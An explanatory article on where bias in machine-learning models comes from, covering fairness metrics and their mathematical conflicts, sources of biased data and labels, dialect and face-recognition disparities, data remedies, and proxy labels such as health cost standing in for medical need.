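# Where AI Bias Comes From, How It Compares with Human Bias, and Why Opaque Models Make It Hard to Remove

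## What does it mean to say that a model is biased?

In machine learning, a model is a computer program that has learned from examples how to turn an input into a prediction. Banks use models to score loan applicants, courts use them to estimate which defendants will reoffend, and language models such as those behind ChatGPT write text in answer to almost any request. Since 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica accused a risk score used in US courts of bias against Black defendants, journalists, regulators and computer scientists have argued about whether such models are biased and how to fix them. A fair amount of that argument is about what "bias" means. The word has at least four meanings in this field, and three of them are often harmless. The other is unfair treatment of social groups, which can be measured in several reasonable ways that conflict with one another.

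### How a model learns

Suppose a bank wants to predict which applicants will fail to repay a loan. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes a case like this. The bank's team gathers records of past borrowers. Each record contains features, such as income, occupation and debt history, and a label showing whether the person repaid the loan. With 1,000 records, the team might train the model on 600, use 100 to choose between versions of it, and keep 300 for a final test on borrowers not used in training.

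The model is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, called parameters or weights. Training means changing those numbers until the predictions fit the labels, and the objective function defines what counts as fitting. It is the quantity that training makes as small (or as large) as possible. Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, give the most common one:

L(f) = Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

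Here xᵢ stands for the features of borrower i, yᵢ for the label (1 for a default, 0 for repayment) and f(xᵢ) for the model's prediction. If the model predicts a 30% risk for a borrower who went on to default, that borrower adds 0.49 to the total. A prediction of 90% would have added only 0.01. The sum depends only on the recorded features, the recorded labels and the form of the formula. If the bank also cares how errors are distributed across groups, it has to add that to the formula separately.

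Most current models are neural networks, which pass the input through many layers of simple connected units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that each weight is the strength of one connection, and that the network learns which patterns in the data are useful. Because no programmer writes those patterns down as rules, nobody can simply look them up afterwards.

Language models learn in stages. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a model learns to predict an enormous body of text and becomes a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it on example answers. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, based on human preferences or, for mathematics and code, an automatic check of the answer. Many recent models also learn at this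 stage to write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

The stages of training vary between models. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents a model with openly published training data, whose base version goes through pretraining, a "midtraining" stage and an extension to longer texts, followed by fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. In Apertus 1.5, another open model, reinforcement learning comes before preference tuning, according to *Represented but misread* (2026). One variant of Olmo 3 goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Each stage has its own examples and objective, so each can introduce bias separately. A few developers publish a saved copy of the model after every stage, which lets outsiders check when a given behaviour appeared.

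### Four senses of the word

In statistics, a method is biased if its errors lean in one direction instead of cancelling out, like those of a bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy every morning. Statisticians often accept some bias in exchange for lower variance, which is how much a method's answers change from one sample of data to the next. A method's expected squared error is the square of its bias plus its variance, plus some noise that no method can remove. Leaving the noise aside, an unbiased method with a variance of 9 has an error of 9, while a method with a bias of 1 and a variance of 4 has an error of 5. Collins notes in *Heuristics and the bias-variance trade-off* that bias tends to fall and variance to rise as a model gets more complex, so a crude rule can beat a sophisticated one.

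Inductive bias is the preference for some patterns over others that lets any learner generalise beyond its examples. Suppose the bank's records show default rates of 30%, 20% and 10% at incomes of $20,000, $30,000 and $40,000. A straight line through these points gives a rate of 15% at $35,000, but infinitely many other curves also pass through them, and together these give every possible rate at $35,000. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980, and *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) repeats, that consistency with the examples never settles which generalisation to adopt, so something else has to, such as a preference for simplicity. Without any inductive bias, a model has no basis for predicting whether a new applicant will default. In large neural networks, the preference is usually soft. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) describes networks that can represent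 a huge range of solutions but favour some of those that fit the data equally well.

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement from a stated standard of logic, probability or consistent choice. Someone who has just watched coverage of a plane crash may overrate the danger of flying because crashes come to mind easily. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky catalogued errors of this kind. Gerd Gigerenzer replied that the mental shortcuts behind them take little effort and often do as well as longer deliberation. Johnson (2024) summarises the dispute in *Varieties of Bias*. Whichever side is right, a judgement can depart from the rules of probability without wronging anyone.

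When people call a model biased, they usually mean social bias, a systematic difference in how it treats or describes social groups that is judged unfair for the task at hand. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum gave a similar definition in a 1996 article that Stoyanovich reprints in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness*. They required the discrimination to be both systematic and unfair, and their examples show why both conditions are needed. An automated credit adviser discriminates reasonably when it turns down people who consistently fail to pay their bills, but it is biased if it gives low ratings to people with ethnic surnames. If a random glitch corrupts the record of one applicant with such a surname, the harm is real but not systematic, because it could have happened to anyone. In the 1991 Gulf War, a clock error made US Patriot missiles less accurate the longer they ran, contributing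 to at least 28 deaths. That error was systematic, but it did not involve unfairness between groups.

The senses overlap. Johnson argues that social bias works much like the assumption, built into human vision, that light comes from above. This assumption lets us see a shaded circle as a bump or a dent when the image alone would allow either. It is usually right, because the sun is overhead, but it produces illusions when the light comes from elsewhere. Suppose Mary applies to three graduate programmes in mathematics. The first evaluator believes women are worse at abstract thought. The second sincerely professes equality but finds, for reasons that would not hold up under questioning, that Mary doesn't seem suitable. The third is a computer program that has learned from past successful students, who were mostly men. All three fill a gap in the evidence by inferring "unsuitable" from "woman",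 but only the first holds a sexist belief. On this view, "bias" is a neutral term for whatever fills such gaps, and some biases are bad. The philosopher Thomas Kelly disagrees, holding that bias is always a departure from a genuine norm and therefore always a fault.

Under either theory, a learner has to favour some conclusions that its evidence does not force, so "remove all bias" is not a coherent instruction. For anyone trying to repair a model, this probably matters more than the choice between the theories. Somebody has to decide which preferences are unfair for which tasks, and statistics cannot supply that judgement.

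### Counting a model's decisions

Statistics can at least show where groups fare differently. Take two groups of 100 loan applicants. Half of group A would default and a fifth of group B would. These shares are the groups' base rates. The model flags some applicants as likely defaulters, and the bank refuses them. (In real life the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid; the example pretends that it does.)

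| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, would default | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged, would repay | 10 | 4 |
| Not flagged, would default | 10 | 4 |
| Not flagged, would repay | 40 | 76 |

Four standard measures come straight out of these counts:

| Measure | What it asks | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | What share of everyone does the model flag? | 50/100 = 50% | 20/100 = 20% |
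| False positive rate (FPR) | What share of those who would repay does it flag? | 10/50 = 20% | 4/80 = 5% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | What share of those who would default does it miss? | 10/50 = 20% | 4/20 = 20% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | What share of those it flags would default? | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |

The model is fair by some measures and unfair by others. Flagged applicants are equally likely to default in both groups, and the model misses the same share of defaulters in each. But a creditworthy person in group A is four times as likely to be wrongly refused as one in group B. The bank approves 50% of group A and 80% of group B, a ratio of 0.625, which would fail the "four-fifths rule" used by US employment regulators. Under that rule, a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's counts as evidence of adverse impact. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints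 Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports that fairness researchers now apply the same convention well beyond hiring.

Calibration, a fifth measure, applies to scores as well as to yes-or-no flags. A score is calibrated within groups if it matches the actual default rate in each group, so that about 30% of the people with a score of 30% default in both group A and group B. A looser version requires only that a given result carry the same risk in both groups. The flags in the table fail even this version: although being flagged carries the same risk in both groups, being cleared carries a 20% risk in group A (10 of 50) and a 5% risk in group B (4 of 80). Those two figures match the false positive rates only because each group happens to have as many false positives as false negatives.

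### Why no model can be equal on every measure

It would be natural to tell the bank to go and build a better model, one that is equal on all counts. Usually it can't. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the measures are tied together within any group by the identity

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

where p is the group's base rate. It follows from simple counting. In a group of N people, pN would default, and the model catches pN × (1−FNR) of them. If its flags are right a fraction PPV of the time, then every correct flag comes with (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiply the two to get the number of false positives, divide by the (1−p)N people who would repay, and the identity drops out.

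In the bank's case, PPV is 0.8 and FNR is 0.2 for both groups. Group A's base rate of 50% gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%. Group B's base rate of 20% gives 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%. The gap in false positive rates comes entirely from the difference in base rates.

The bank can close the gap in false positive rates, but the model would then make more mistakes overall. To lower group A's rate to 5% while keeping 80% of that group's flags correct, the model would have to miss 80% of group A's defaulters instead of 20%. Or the bank could raise group B's rate to 20%, but it would wrongly refuse 16 of that group's good borrowers instead of 4, and only half of the group's flags would be correct.

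The dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used in courts, stems from this arithmetic. ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, answered that a high-risk rating carried the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Both findings were correct. In the records that Chouldechova analysed, covering 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With everything else equal, the difference in p/(1−p), where p is the share who reoffended, would make the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders, which raises the ratio further.

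None of this shows that COMPAS is unbiased, though. The identity treats the recorded outcomes as accurate, but the records only show arrests. Suresh and Guttag point out that police patrol minority communities more heavily, so the same conduct is more likely to lead to an arrest there. Some of the gap between 51% and 39% may reflect policing, and comparing error rates within the same records cannot show how much.

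Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores. Their three conditions are calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for people who turn out positive (here, those who default), and equal average scores across groups for people who turn out negative. A risk score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

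If a score is calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate p. Suppose two groups have different base rates, but the positives have the same average score x in both groups and the negatives have the same average score y. Then p = p·x + (1−p)·y must hold for both groups' values of p, which is possible only if x = 1 and y = 0, meaning perfect prediction. The same limit applies whether the scores come from a computer or from a parole board that puts numbers on its hunches.

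*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) takes the most pessimistic view of the conflict between fairness criteria, which it traces back to research on educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s. It proves that passing a finite checklist of fairness criteria never certifies a model as fair, because the model will always violate some further criterion if the two groups' data differ at all. The proof is sound, but it counts every statistical difference between the groups as potential unfairness, and the violated criterion may be one that nobody has reason to care about. The paper also shows that approximate fairness remains possible, though it reduces predictive power, and the reduction grows with the gap in base rates.

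*The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and Drushchak, 2023) shows that many models satisfy several supposedly incompatible criteria at once if practitioners accept small differences between groups instead of requiring exact equality. The identity suggests that this will work when the groups' base rates are close. With base rates of 30% and 25%, and the same PPV and FNR as the bank's model, the false positive rates are 8.6% and 6.7%, a gap that many people would accept. With base rates of 50% and 20%, the gap is fifteen percentage points. Kleinberg and colleagues similarly proved an approximate version of their theorem, which shows that the closer a score comes to meeting all three conditions, the closer the situation must be to equal base rates or perfect prediction.

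Other ways around the impossibility change the problem. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes one approach, which keeps the scores calibrated and equalises error rates only in the final yes-or-no decisions. This usually requires a separate cut-off for each group, so two applicants with identical scores can get different decisions because of their group. Many people would call that unfair too. The paper also drops the assumption that base rates are fixed and lets people change their behaviour in response to the decision rule.

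Someone therefore usually has to choose between measures of fairness, and the sensible choice depends on what happens to the people the model flags. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives three examples. If a medical screening test leads only to a second look, it may be best to equalise the rate of missed cases across groups. If the decision is whether to detain someone, equal false positive rates matter most, because each false positive is a person locked up who would not have offended. A doctor who applies one risk-score threshold to every patient needs the score to be calibrated, or it is useless.

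### Where the harm gets in

A gap on any of these measures shows that two groups fare differently but not why, and the right fix depends on the cause. Suresh and Guttag describe a medical researcher who trains a model to detect heart attacks from hospital records. The model misses more heart attacks in women than in men, and the researcher suspects that the records include too few women who had heart attacks. After the researcher adds more such cases and retrains the model, its performance for women improves. A colleague is building a model to select lab technicians from their CVs, using people's ratings of earlier candidates as the labels. This model rates few women as suitable, and it still does after the colleague adds many more examples of women and retrains it.

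The heart-attack data had accurate labels but too few cases. In the hiring data, the ratings themselves were prejudiced, so every new record had the same prejudice in its label, and the model only learned it more thoroughly from more data.

Suresh and Guttag sort such causes into seven types, which span the stages from data collection to the model's use. Historical bias comes from inequality in the world, so even perfectly accurate data can lead a model to link "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men. Representation bias comes from a sample with too few people from some group, as in the heart-attack records. Measurement bias comes from recording a stand-in for the thing that matters, such as arrests in place of crimes or the technicians' ratings in place of ability. A stand-in that the model predicts is called a proxy label. A well-known example is the use of health costs in place of health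 needs.

The other four arise later. Aggregation bias comes from fitting one model to groups for whom the same input means different things. For example, general-purpose language tools misinterpret tweets by gang-involved young people in Chicago, where an apparent threat could be a line from a local rapper. Learning bias comes from choices in training, such as an objective that raises overall accuracy but lowers it for one group. Evaluation bias comes from testing on data that doesn't represent the people the model will be used on. Dark-skinned women made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two common face benchmarks, so tests on those benchmarks didn't show how badly commercial systems performed for these women. Deployment bias comes from using a model for something other than its purpose, as when courts use a tool built to predict reoffending to help decide the length of a sentence.

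The categories can overlap in a single system. Suresh and Guttag deliberately give no checklist of fixes, but their framework does rule some out. Collecting more data can help with representation bias because it changes who is in the sample, but it will probably do nothing for measurement bias because it leaves the labels as they were. New labels won't help a model that was trained on very few examples of the people it fails on.

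A wrong diagnosis can also be hard to notice, because a faulty label corrupts the test as well as the training. If the hiring model reproduces the old ratings exactly, its error rates against those ratings are zero for both men and women. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites a 2026 experiment by Sariola and colleagues that found a similar problem. After they resampled hiring data to match the groups' base rates, the usual measures indicated parity. But a disparity of about 10% remained when they measured again with data from an audit study, in which researchers compare how employers respond to otherwise similar applicants from different groups.

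## How do skewed training data produce a biased model?

Training data can be skewed because a group is missing or rare, because the data accurately record an unequal past, or because the people who labeled them were prejudiced or inconsistent. Any of these can leave a model with the same gap between groups, but which remedy works depends on the kind of skew. For example, more data improved the heart-attack model but did nothing for the hiring model.

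### Groups that are missing or rare

Training usually pushes down an average error. If group g makes up a share w of the training records, and the model's error on that group is e, then

average error = Σ w(g) × e(g)

Suppose 95% of a bank's past borrowers belong to a majority and 5% to a minority, and the model misjudges 10% of each group. If a change to the model's weights lowers the majority's error rate to 9% and raises the minority's to 20%, the average error rate changes by 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × 10 = −0.45 percentage points, from 10% to 9.55%. Training to reduce average error therefore favors the change, even though it doubles the minority's chance of being misjudged. The same would be true for any minority smaller than one eleventh of the data.

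The bank faces this trade-off only if one formula can't suit both groups. Irregular income might predict default among salaried borrowers but not among seasonal farm workers, and a simple model has a single weight for it. A more flexible model could learn a separate rule for farm workers, but only from very few people. The standard error of an estimated rate, which is roughly how far off it will be by chance, is √(p(1−p)/n) for a true rate p and n records. With 1,000 records and a true default rate of 20% in both groups, the estimate is typically off by 1.3 points for the 950 majority borrowers and by 5.7 points for the 50 minority borrowers. The bank therefore knows less about the minority borrowers, even if the error happens to favour them.

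Too few records can lead to medical errors. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (Kulkarni and Visweswaran, 2026) describes a genomic reference database that included too few people of African ancestry, so geneticists misread harmless variants as causes of cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle.

In the best-known case, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that classify people in photographs as male or female. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% and 86.2% of two existing benchmarks, so the researchers built their own from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist gave each face its final label on a six-point scale of skin type, which the researchers preferred to race because racial categories change from country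 to country and cover many skin tones. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

The older benchmarks could hide a high error rate for darker-skinned women behind a low average. A program that failed on 34.7% of these women and 0.8% of everyone else would have an average error rate of only 2.3% on the older benchmark where they are 4.4% of the people. Its average would be 8% on the parliamentary portraits, where they are 21.3%.

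Skewed training data probably contributed to the errors reported in *Gender Shades*, but the paper doesn't prove it. Buolamwini and Gebru tested finished products from outside, and the shares they counted were in test sets, not the companies' training data. They also mention camera settings as a possible cause. Default settings expose lighter skin better, so a photograph of a dark face may hold less detail. The official portraits had steady lighting and poses, which makes bad photography a weaker explanation here, though it could still have spoiled the pictures that the companies trained on.

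Those error rates are out of date, but the problem persists. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs a continuing test of software that checks whether two photographs show the same person. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reported in September that the ranking of the best systems had changed and that differences between demographic groups remained. In Britain, London's Metropolitan Police are piloting face recognition on officers' phones. CaraComp's *AI Facial Recognition Bias* (2026), a page from a company that sells face-matching software, gives 9.9%, for Black women, as the highest false positive rate in the research behind the pilot. This figure can't be compared with the 34.7% to show a trend, because matching a face is a different task from guessing someone's sex, and the false positive rate depends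 on how close a match the police require.

### Accents and dialects

A group's share of the population can be very different from its share of the text that language models learn from. Nigerian Pidgin has about 120 million speakers, according to Adelani, Doğruöz and colleagues in *Does Generative AI speak Nigerian-Pidgin?*, but people seldom wrote it until recently. Test sets can also underrepresent groups. *AfriVox*, by Awobade, Sanni and colleagues, found that benchmarks for speech models badly underrepresented African languages and non-native accents of English and French.

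A model that has seen plenty of English can still predict one dialect less well than another. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) compared texts in Standard American English with versions of the same texts in African American Vernacular English (AAVE). All nine base models it tested predicted the AAVE versions less well. The average gap in prediction loss was 0.56 per token (a token is a word or piece of a word), which means the models typically gave the next token about 1.75 times as much probability in Standard American English as in AAVE.

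Yang also compared gradients, the directions in which individual training examples would push a model's weights. If a model learned from what a text means and ignored its dialect, the standard and AAVE versions of a problem should push in nearly the same direction. On a scale where 1 means identical directions, these pairs scored 0.35 on average, while pairs of unrelated texts in Standard American English scored 0.57. Randomly dropping 15% of the letters from a standard text had about the same effect as translating it into AAVE. What a model learns from standard text may therefore carry over poorly to AAVE, and a large supply of standard English can't be counted on to make up for a shortage of AAVE.

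Models also lost 3.09 percentage points of accuracy on reasoning problems when the question was in AAVE, but at most 1.23 when it was full of typing errors or in another language. Unfamiliar spelling therefore can't fully explain the drop. Yang trained no models and so could not establish when these gaps arise or whether a different mix of training text would prevent them.

A model can interpret a dialect correctly and still associate its speakers with worse traits. Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University in Canada tested for this by adapting the "matched guise" technique, which linguists developed in the 1960s. In the original version, people rate recordings of one speaker saying the same thing in different accents. The new version, described in Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), used 260 groups of sentences, each expressing one meaning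 in Standard American English, AAVE, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. The researchers gave these to ten open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and measured how strongly each model linked the writer, as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate, with words such as "reliable" or "shady". This produced more than half a million scores.

The models associated different dialects with different stereotypes. Earlier studies had compared only Standard American English with AAVE, so it was unclear whether models were reacting to race or to the dialect's low prestige. Adding two Nigerian varieties, one standard and one nonstandard, helps separate the effects of race and prestige.

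Abdullah told Smith (2026), in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, that any difference in the models' responses had to come from the dialect, because the meaning stayed the same and nobody mentioned race to the models. That is a good argument about what triggers the bias, but it doesn't show what caused it, because the experiment varied the sentences and not the training data. Abdullah thinks the models learned prejudice from text that people wrote, and there is plenty of human prejudice to learn. When researchers phoned American landlords in the 1990s and 2000s, the landlords offered fewer viewings to callers who sounded Black. Still, the later stages of training could have added to the bias or weakened it.

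Studies of speech have the same limit. *VIBE* (2026) tested how much audio models' open-ended answers change with the speaker's accent, then repeated the test on a second set of recordings with different first languages and more varied sentences. The models ranked in roughly the same order from most to least biased (a rank correlation of 0.76), and the bias was again largest when they gave advice and smallest when they reviewed job candidates. The second set had only 24 speakers, but the agreement makes it unlikely that the bias comes from a quirk of one set of recordings. It provides little evidence about what was in the training data. To show that the data caused the bias, researchers would have to train the same model twice, on collections that differ only in how they represent an accent or dialect, and compare the results.

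### Accurate records of an unequal past

Even when the training data are complete and accurate, a model can learn to link engineering with men because employers kept women out of the profession for decades.

Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski (2023) would not call this bias. In *A survey on bias in machine learning research*, they reserve the word for systematic errors and treat a real and well-studied difference between groups as a characteristic of those groups, however unfair it is to them. They have a point, since there is no wrong measurement to correct, but an accurate record can still be the wrong basis for a decision. A doctor wants a model to use real differences in heart disease between women and men. But when an employer is hiring an engineer, the fact that few women were allowed to design bridges in 1970 is no evidence of whether this applicant can design one.

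In text, the past reaches the model through the company that words keep. The standard measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) ]

Suppose that in a million short stretches of text, "nurse" appears in 1,000, "she" in 100,000 and "he" in 200,000. By chance, "nurse" would appear with "she" in about 100 stretches and with "he" in about 200. If the actual counts are 400 and 100, the PMI is log₂(400/100) = 2 for "she" and log₂(100/200) = −1 for "he". "Nurse" is then associated with women in this text even though "he" is the more common word, and this can happen without any sentence stating that nurses are women.

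Word embeddings capture these patterns by giving each word a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers, so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. Word2Vec, a popular program from 2013, in effect compresses a large table of PMI values. Buolamwini and Gebru report that when Bolukbasi and colleagues used Word2Vec in 2016 to complete the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to X", it returned "homemaker" for X.

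In 2017 Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan introduced a more systematic check, the word-embedding association test. It takes two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as words for women and words for men, and gives any other word w the score

s(w) = average cos(w, a) − average cos(w, b)

where a runs over A, b runs over B, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles). The test then compares the average scores of two sets of target words, such as the names of careers and words about family, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of all the scores. To see whether chance could explain the result, it reshuffles the target words between the two sets many times.

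The three researchers applied the test to embeddings trained on a huge sample of the web. The more strongly an occupation's vector leaned towards women, the larger women's actual share of that occupation in the United States, with a correlation of about 0.9. They also found that names common among white Americans lay closer to pleasant words than names common among Black Americans did. The embeddings had learned both an accurate record of inequality in employment and the writers' racial prejudice from the same body of text.

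Current language models compute a new vector for each word in its context, so they have no single fixed table to test in this way. They still learn which words tend to appear together, and researchers have since tracked such corpus statistics across 780 checkpoints (model copies saved during training).

### Labels from prejudiced or inconsistent people

Prejudice biases a model more directly when people supply the labels. Suppose 40% of male and 40% of female applicants for a job are suitable, but the raters who label them reject one in four of the suitable women. The records will then list 40% of men and 30% of women as suitable. A model that fits these records perfectly will reproduce the ten-point gap and, as with the lab technicians, more records from the same raters won't close it.

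Inconsistent labels can bias a model even when the raters have no prejudice, because careless mistakes only partly cancel out. Suppose 40% of men and 40% of women are suitable for a job, and raters misjudge 10% of men and 25% of women, whether suitable or not, perhaps because they have seen fewer women's careers. Even if a model could identify every suitable person from the application, it would learn from the labels that a suitable man has a 90% chance of being rated suitable and a suitable woman a 75% chance. If the employer interviews everyone above 80%, every suitable man gets an interview and no woman does. Comparing only the overall rates in the data would not reveal this problem, because the raters label 45% of women suitable, which is higher than the 42% for men.

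Measuring instruments, like careless raters, can introduce errors into training data. Kulkarni and Visweswaran give the example of pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through the skin, and whose accuracy varies with skin tone. A model trained on the readings can reproduce the errors or even amplify them. Doctors' diagnoses can also be unreliable training data, because they can reflect the clinician's assumptions or the hospital's resources as well as the patient's disease.

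### Why deleting the protected attribute fails

A model can remain biased after race or sex is removed from its training data, because other variables can correlate with them. Suppose two groups of equal size have equally good credit, but loan officers used to approve 70% of group B and only 40% of group A. The bank deletes the group from its records but keeps each borrower's district. In group A, 80% live in the north of the city, compared with 20% of group B. The past approval rate is therefore 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 70% = 46% in the north and 64% in the south. A model trained only on district will favour the south, and its average predicted approval rate will be about 50% for group A and 60% for group B.

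Deletion has cut the gap from 30 points to 11. But the bank has many other features, such as occupation, first language and shopping habits, and each adds a little information about the group. As the group becomes easier to infer, the gap grows back towards 30 points.

With rich data, the inference can be almost perfect. Yang trained a simple classifier to identify from a language model's internal numbers whether a question was written in AAVE or Standard American English, and it was right at least 99% of the time for all nine models tested. Kulkarni and Visweswaran report that neural networks can detect race, sex and age from an electrocardiogram (ECG), the trace of the heart's electrical activity. Gender also remains detectable in résumés. Deleting one column therefore can't guarantee that a model won't use the information in its decisions, although these results don't prove that it does.

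In some of the cases above, there was nothing to delete. The Dalhousie researchers, for example, never gave their models anyone's race. Deletion also prevents the bank from comparing error rates between groups, or correcting them, because it no longer knows who belongs to which group.

### What the data remedies can repair

More data from an underrepresented group help in two ways. They reduce sampling error. With 800 minority borrowers instead of 50, the typical error in the estimated default rate falls from 5.7 points to 1.4. They also give the group more weight in the average error that training minimizes, so training no longer lowers accuracy for that group in exchange for small gains elsewhere. The new records have to come from the underrepresented group, because doubling the whole data set leaves the split at 95 to 5.

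Reweighting gives the minority more influence on training without collecting more data. The bank multiplies each minority record's error by 10 and each majority record's by about 0.53, so that each group carries half of the total weight. Before reweighting, a change that made the model one point better for the majority and ten points worse for the minority lowered the average error. The same change now raises the weighted average by 4.5 points, so training no longer favours it. But the bank still has only 50 minority borrowers, with the same 5.7-point uncertainty about them, and one mislabelled record among them now counts as much as 19 majority records.

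Worst-group training drops the average altogether. It looks for the weights θ that make the largest group error as small as possible:

minimise over θ: the maximum over groups g of e(g, θ)

The program keeps shifting weight to whichever group currently has the highest error. This protects small groups well but sometimes raises the average error considerably. Suppose the minority makes up 5% of the data, and the error is 8% for the majority and 20% for the minority. A change to 12% and 18% counts as an improvement under this method, even though it raises the average error from 8.6% to 12.3%. The method also works poorly with large neural networks that can memorise their training records. Once such a network makes no errors in training, the method has no worst group to give more weight to, however badly the network does on new people from the small group. Developers therefore have to stop training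 early or restrain the network's weights in some other way.

Even when the data are balanced, a model may need this kind of correction. Kulkarni and Visweswaran cite a study of 56 programs that detect irregular heart rhythms, whose underlying data they describe as relatively balanced. The study found a 39% difference in accuracy between Black and Asian patients, although overall scores were similar. When the study's researchers retrained their model with an added constraint, the differences by sex, race and age shrank a great deal and performance fell modestly.

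Collecting more data does not help when the data accurately record an unequal past, because the new records will show the same inequality. Reweighting can help if the weights depend on the outcome as well as on the group. In the earlier example of two groups of 100 borrowers, half of group A and a fifth of group B default. If defaulters get a weight of 0.7 in A and 1.75 in B, and those who repay get 1.3 in A and about 0.81 in B, both groups appear to default at 35%. For text, a developer can add a copy of every sentence with "he" and "she" swapped, which gives "nurse" the same PMI with both words.

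Whether that's an improvement depends on the purpose. Few people would object to removing the link between nurses and women from a program that screens job applications. But weighting the bank's records hides a real difference in risk between the groups. A model with little other information would estimate everyone's risk at about 35%, which is too low for group A and too high for group B, so borrowers in A might get loans they can't repay. Worst-group training can't replace weighting here because it trains the model to predict outcomes well for every group, without equalising the outcomes themselves.

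None of the three methods corrects prejudiced labels, because all of them treat the labels as accurate. Adding records repeats the raters' verdicts, and worst-group training pushes the model to agree with them. If somebody knew how large the prejudice was, reweighting could bring the women's recorded rate of suitability back from 30% to 40%, but it would do so by counting the accepted women more heavily. The suitable women whom the raters turned down would still be labeled unsuitable, and if the raters had been especially hard on women who took time off to raise children, the model would be too.

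The employer needs better labels. These could come from raters who can't see the applicant's sex, or from how well the people it hired did the job. But nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done, as with the borrowers the bank refused.

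## How can the objective produce bias when the data are accurate?

A hospital can end up with a biased model even if every figure in its billing records is correct. This can happen when it wants to know which patients are sickest but trains the model to predict which will be most expensive. Cost is then a proxy label for need. Unlike the prejudiced ratings of lab technicians, the cost data contain no mistakes that better raters could correct.

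### The health-cost study

Large US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to pick candidates. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), which Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

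The researchers had records from a large academic hospital on 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients. The software calculated a risk score from a year of each patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medication and costs but not race. Patients at or above the 97th percentile automatically became candidates for the programme. Those above the 55th were referred to their own doctor to be considered for it. Outside auditors usually see only a product's outputs, but this team also had the software's inputs and objective, and data on the patients' later health.

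At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia and kidney function than white patients with the same score. Of the patients above the automatic cut-off, 17.7% were Black. The researchers then ran a simulation in which they replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. The Black share rose to 46.5%. This figure is better read as a measure of how large the gap was than as what a fixed algorithm would achieve, which is how it's often quoted, because the simulation used patients' actual later illnesses, which no model can know in advance.

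The software predicted patients' medical costs for the next year, and its scores were roughly calibrated for both Black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so the researchers point to other barriers to care, such as transport, jobs and childcare, distrust of doctors, and the way doctors treat Black patients.

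Doctors who reviewed the lower-scoring candidates did little to correct this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within each score band would have made that share 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health in each band would have made it 26.9%.

### Why a perfect cost predictor keeps the gap

Suppose one group of patients generates $1,000 in costs for each unit of need, and another group, which sees doctors less often, generates $700. A programme that admits everyone with predicted costs of at least $10,000 will admit patients from the first group once their need reaches 10 units, but patients from the second group only once their need reaches about 14.3 units (10,000/700).

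Even if the model predicted every patient's costs exactly, the two thresholds would still be 10 and 14.3. Its squared error would be zero, so training would have nothing left to correct. More data would only bring a weaker model closer to this result. The gap also can't come from reducing the average error by favouring the majority, because a perfect model has no errors to trade between groups.

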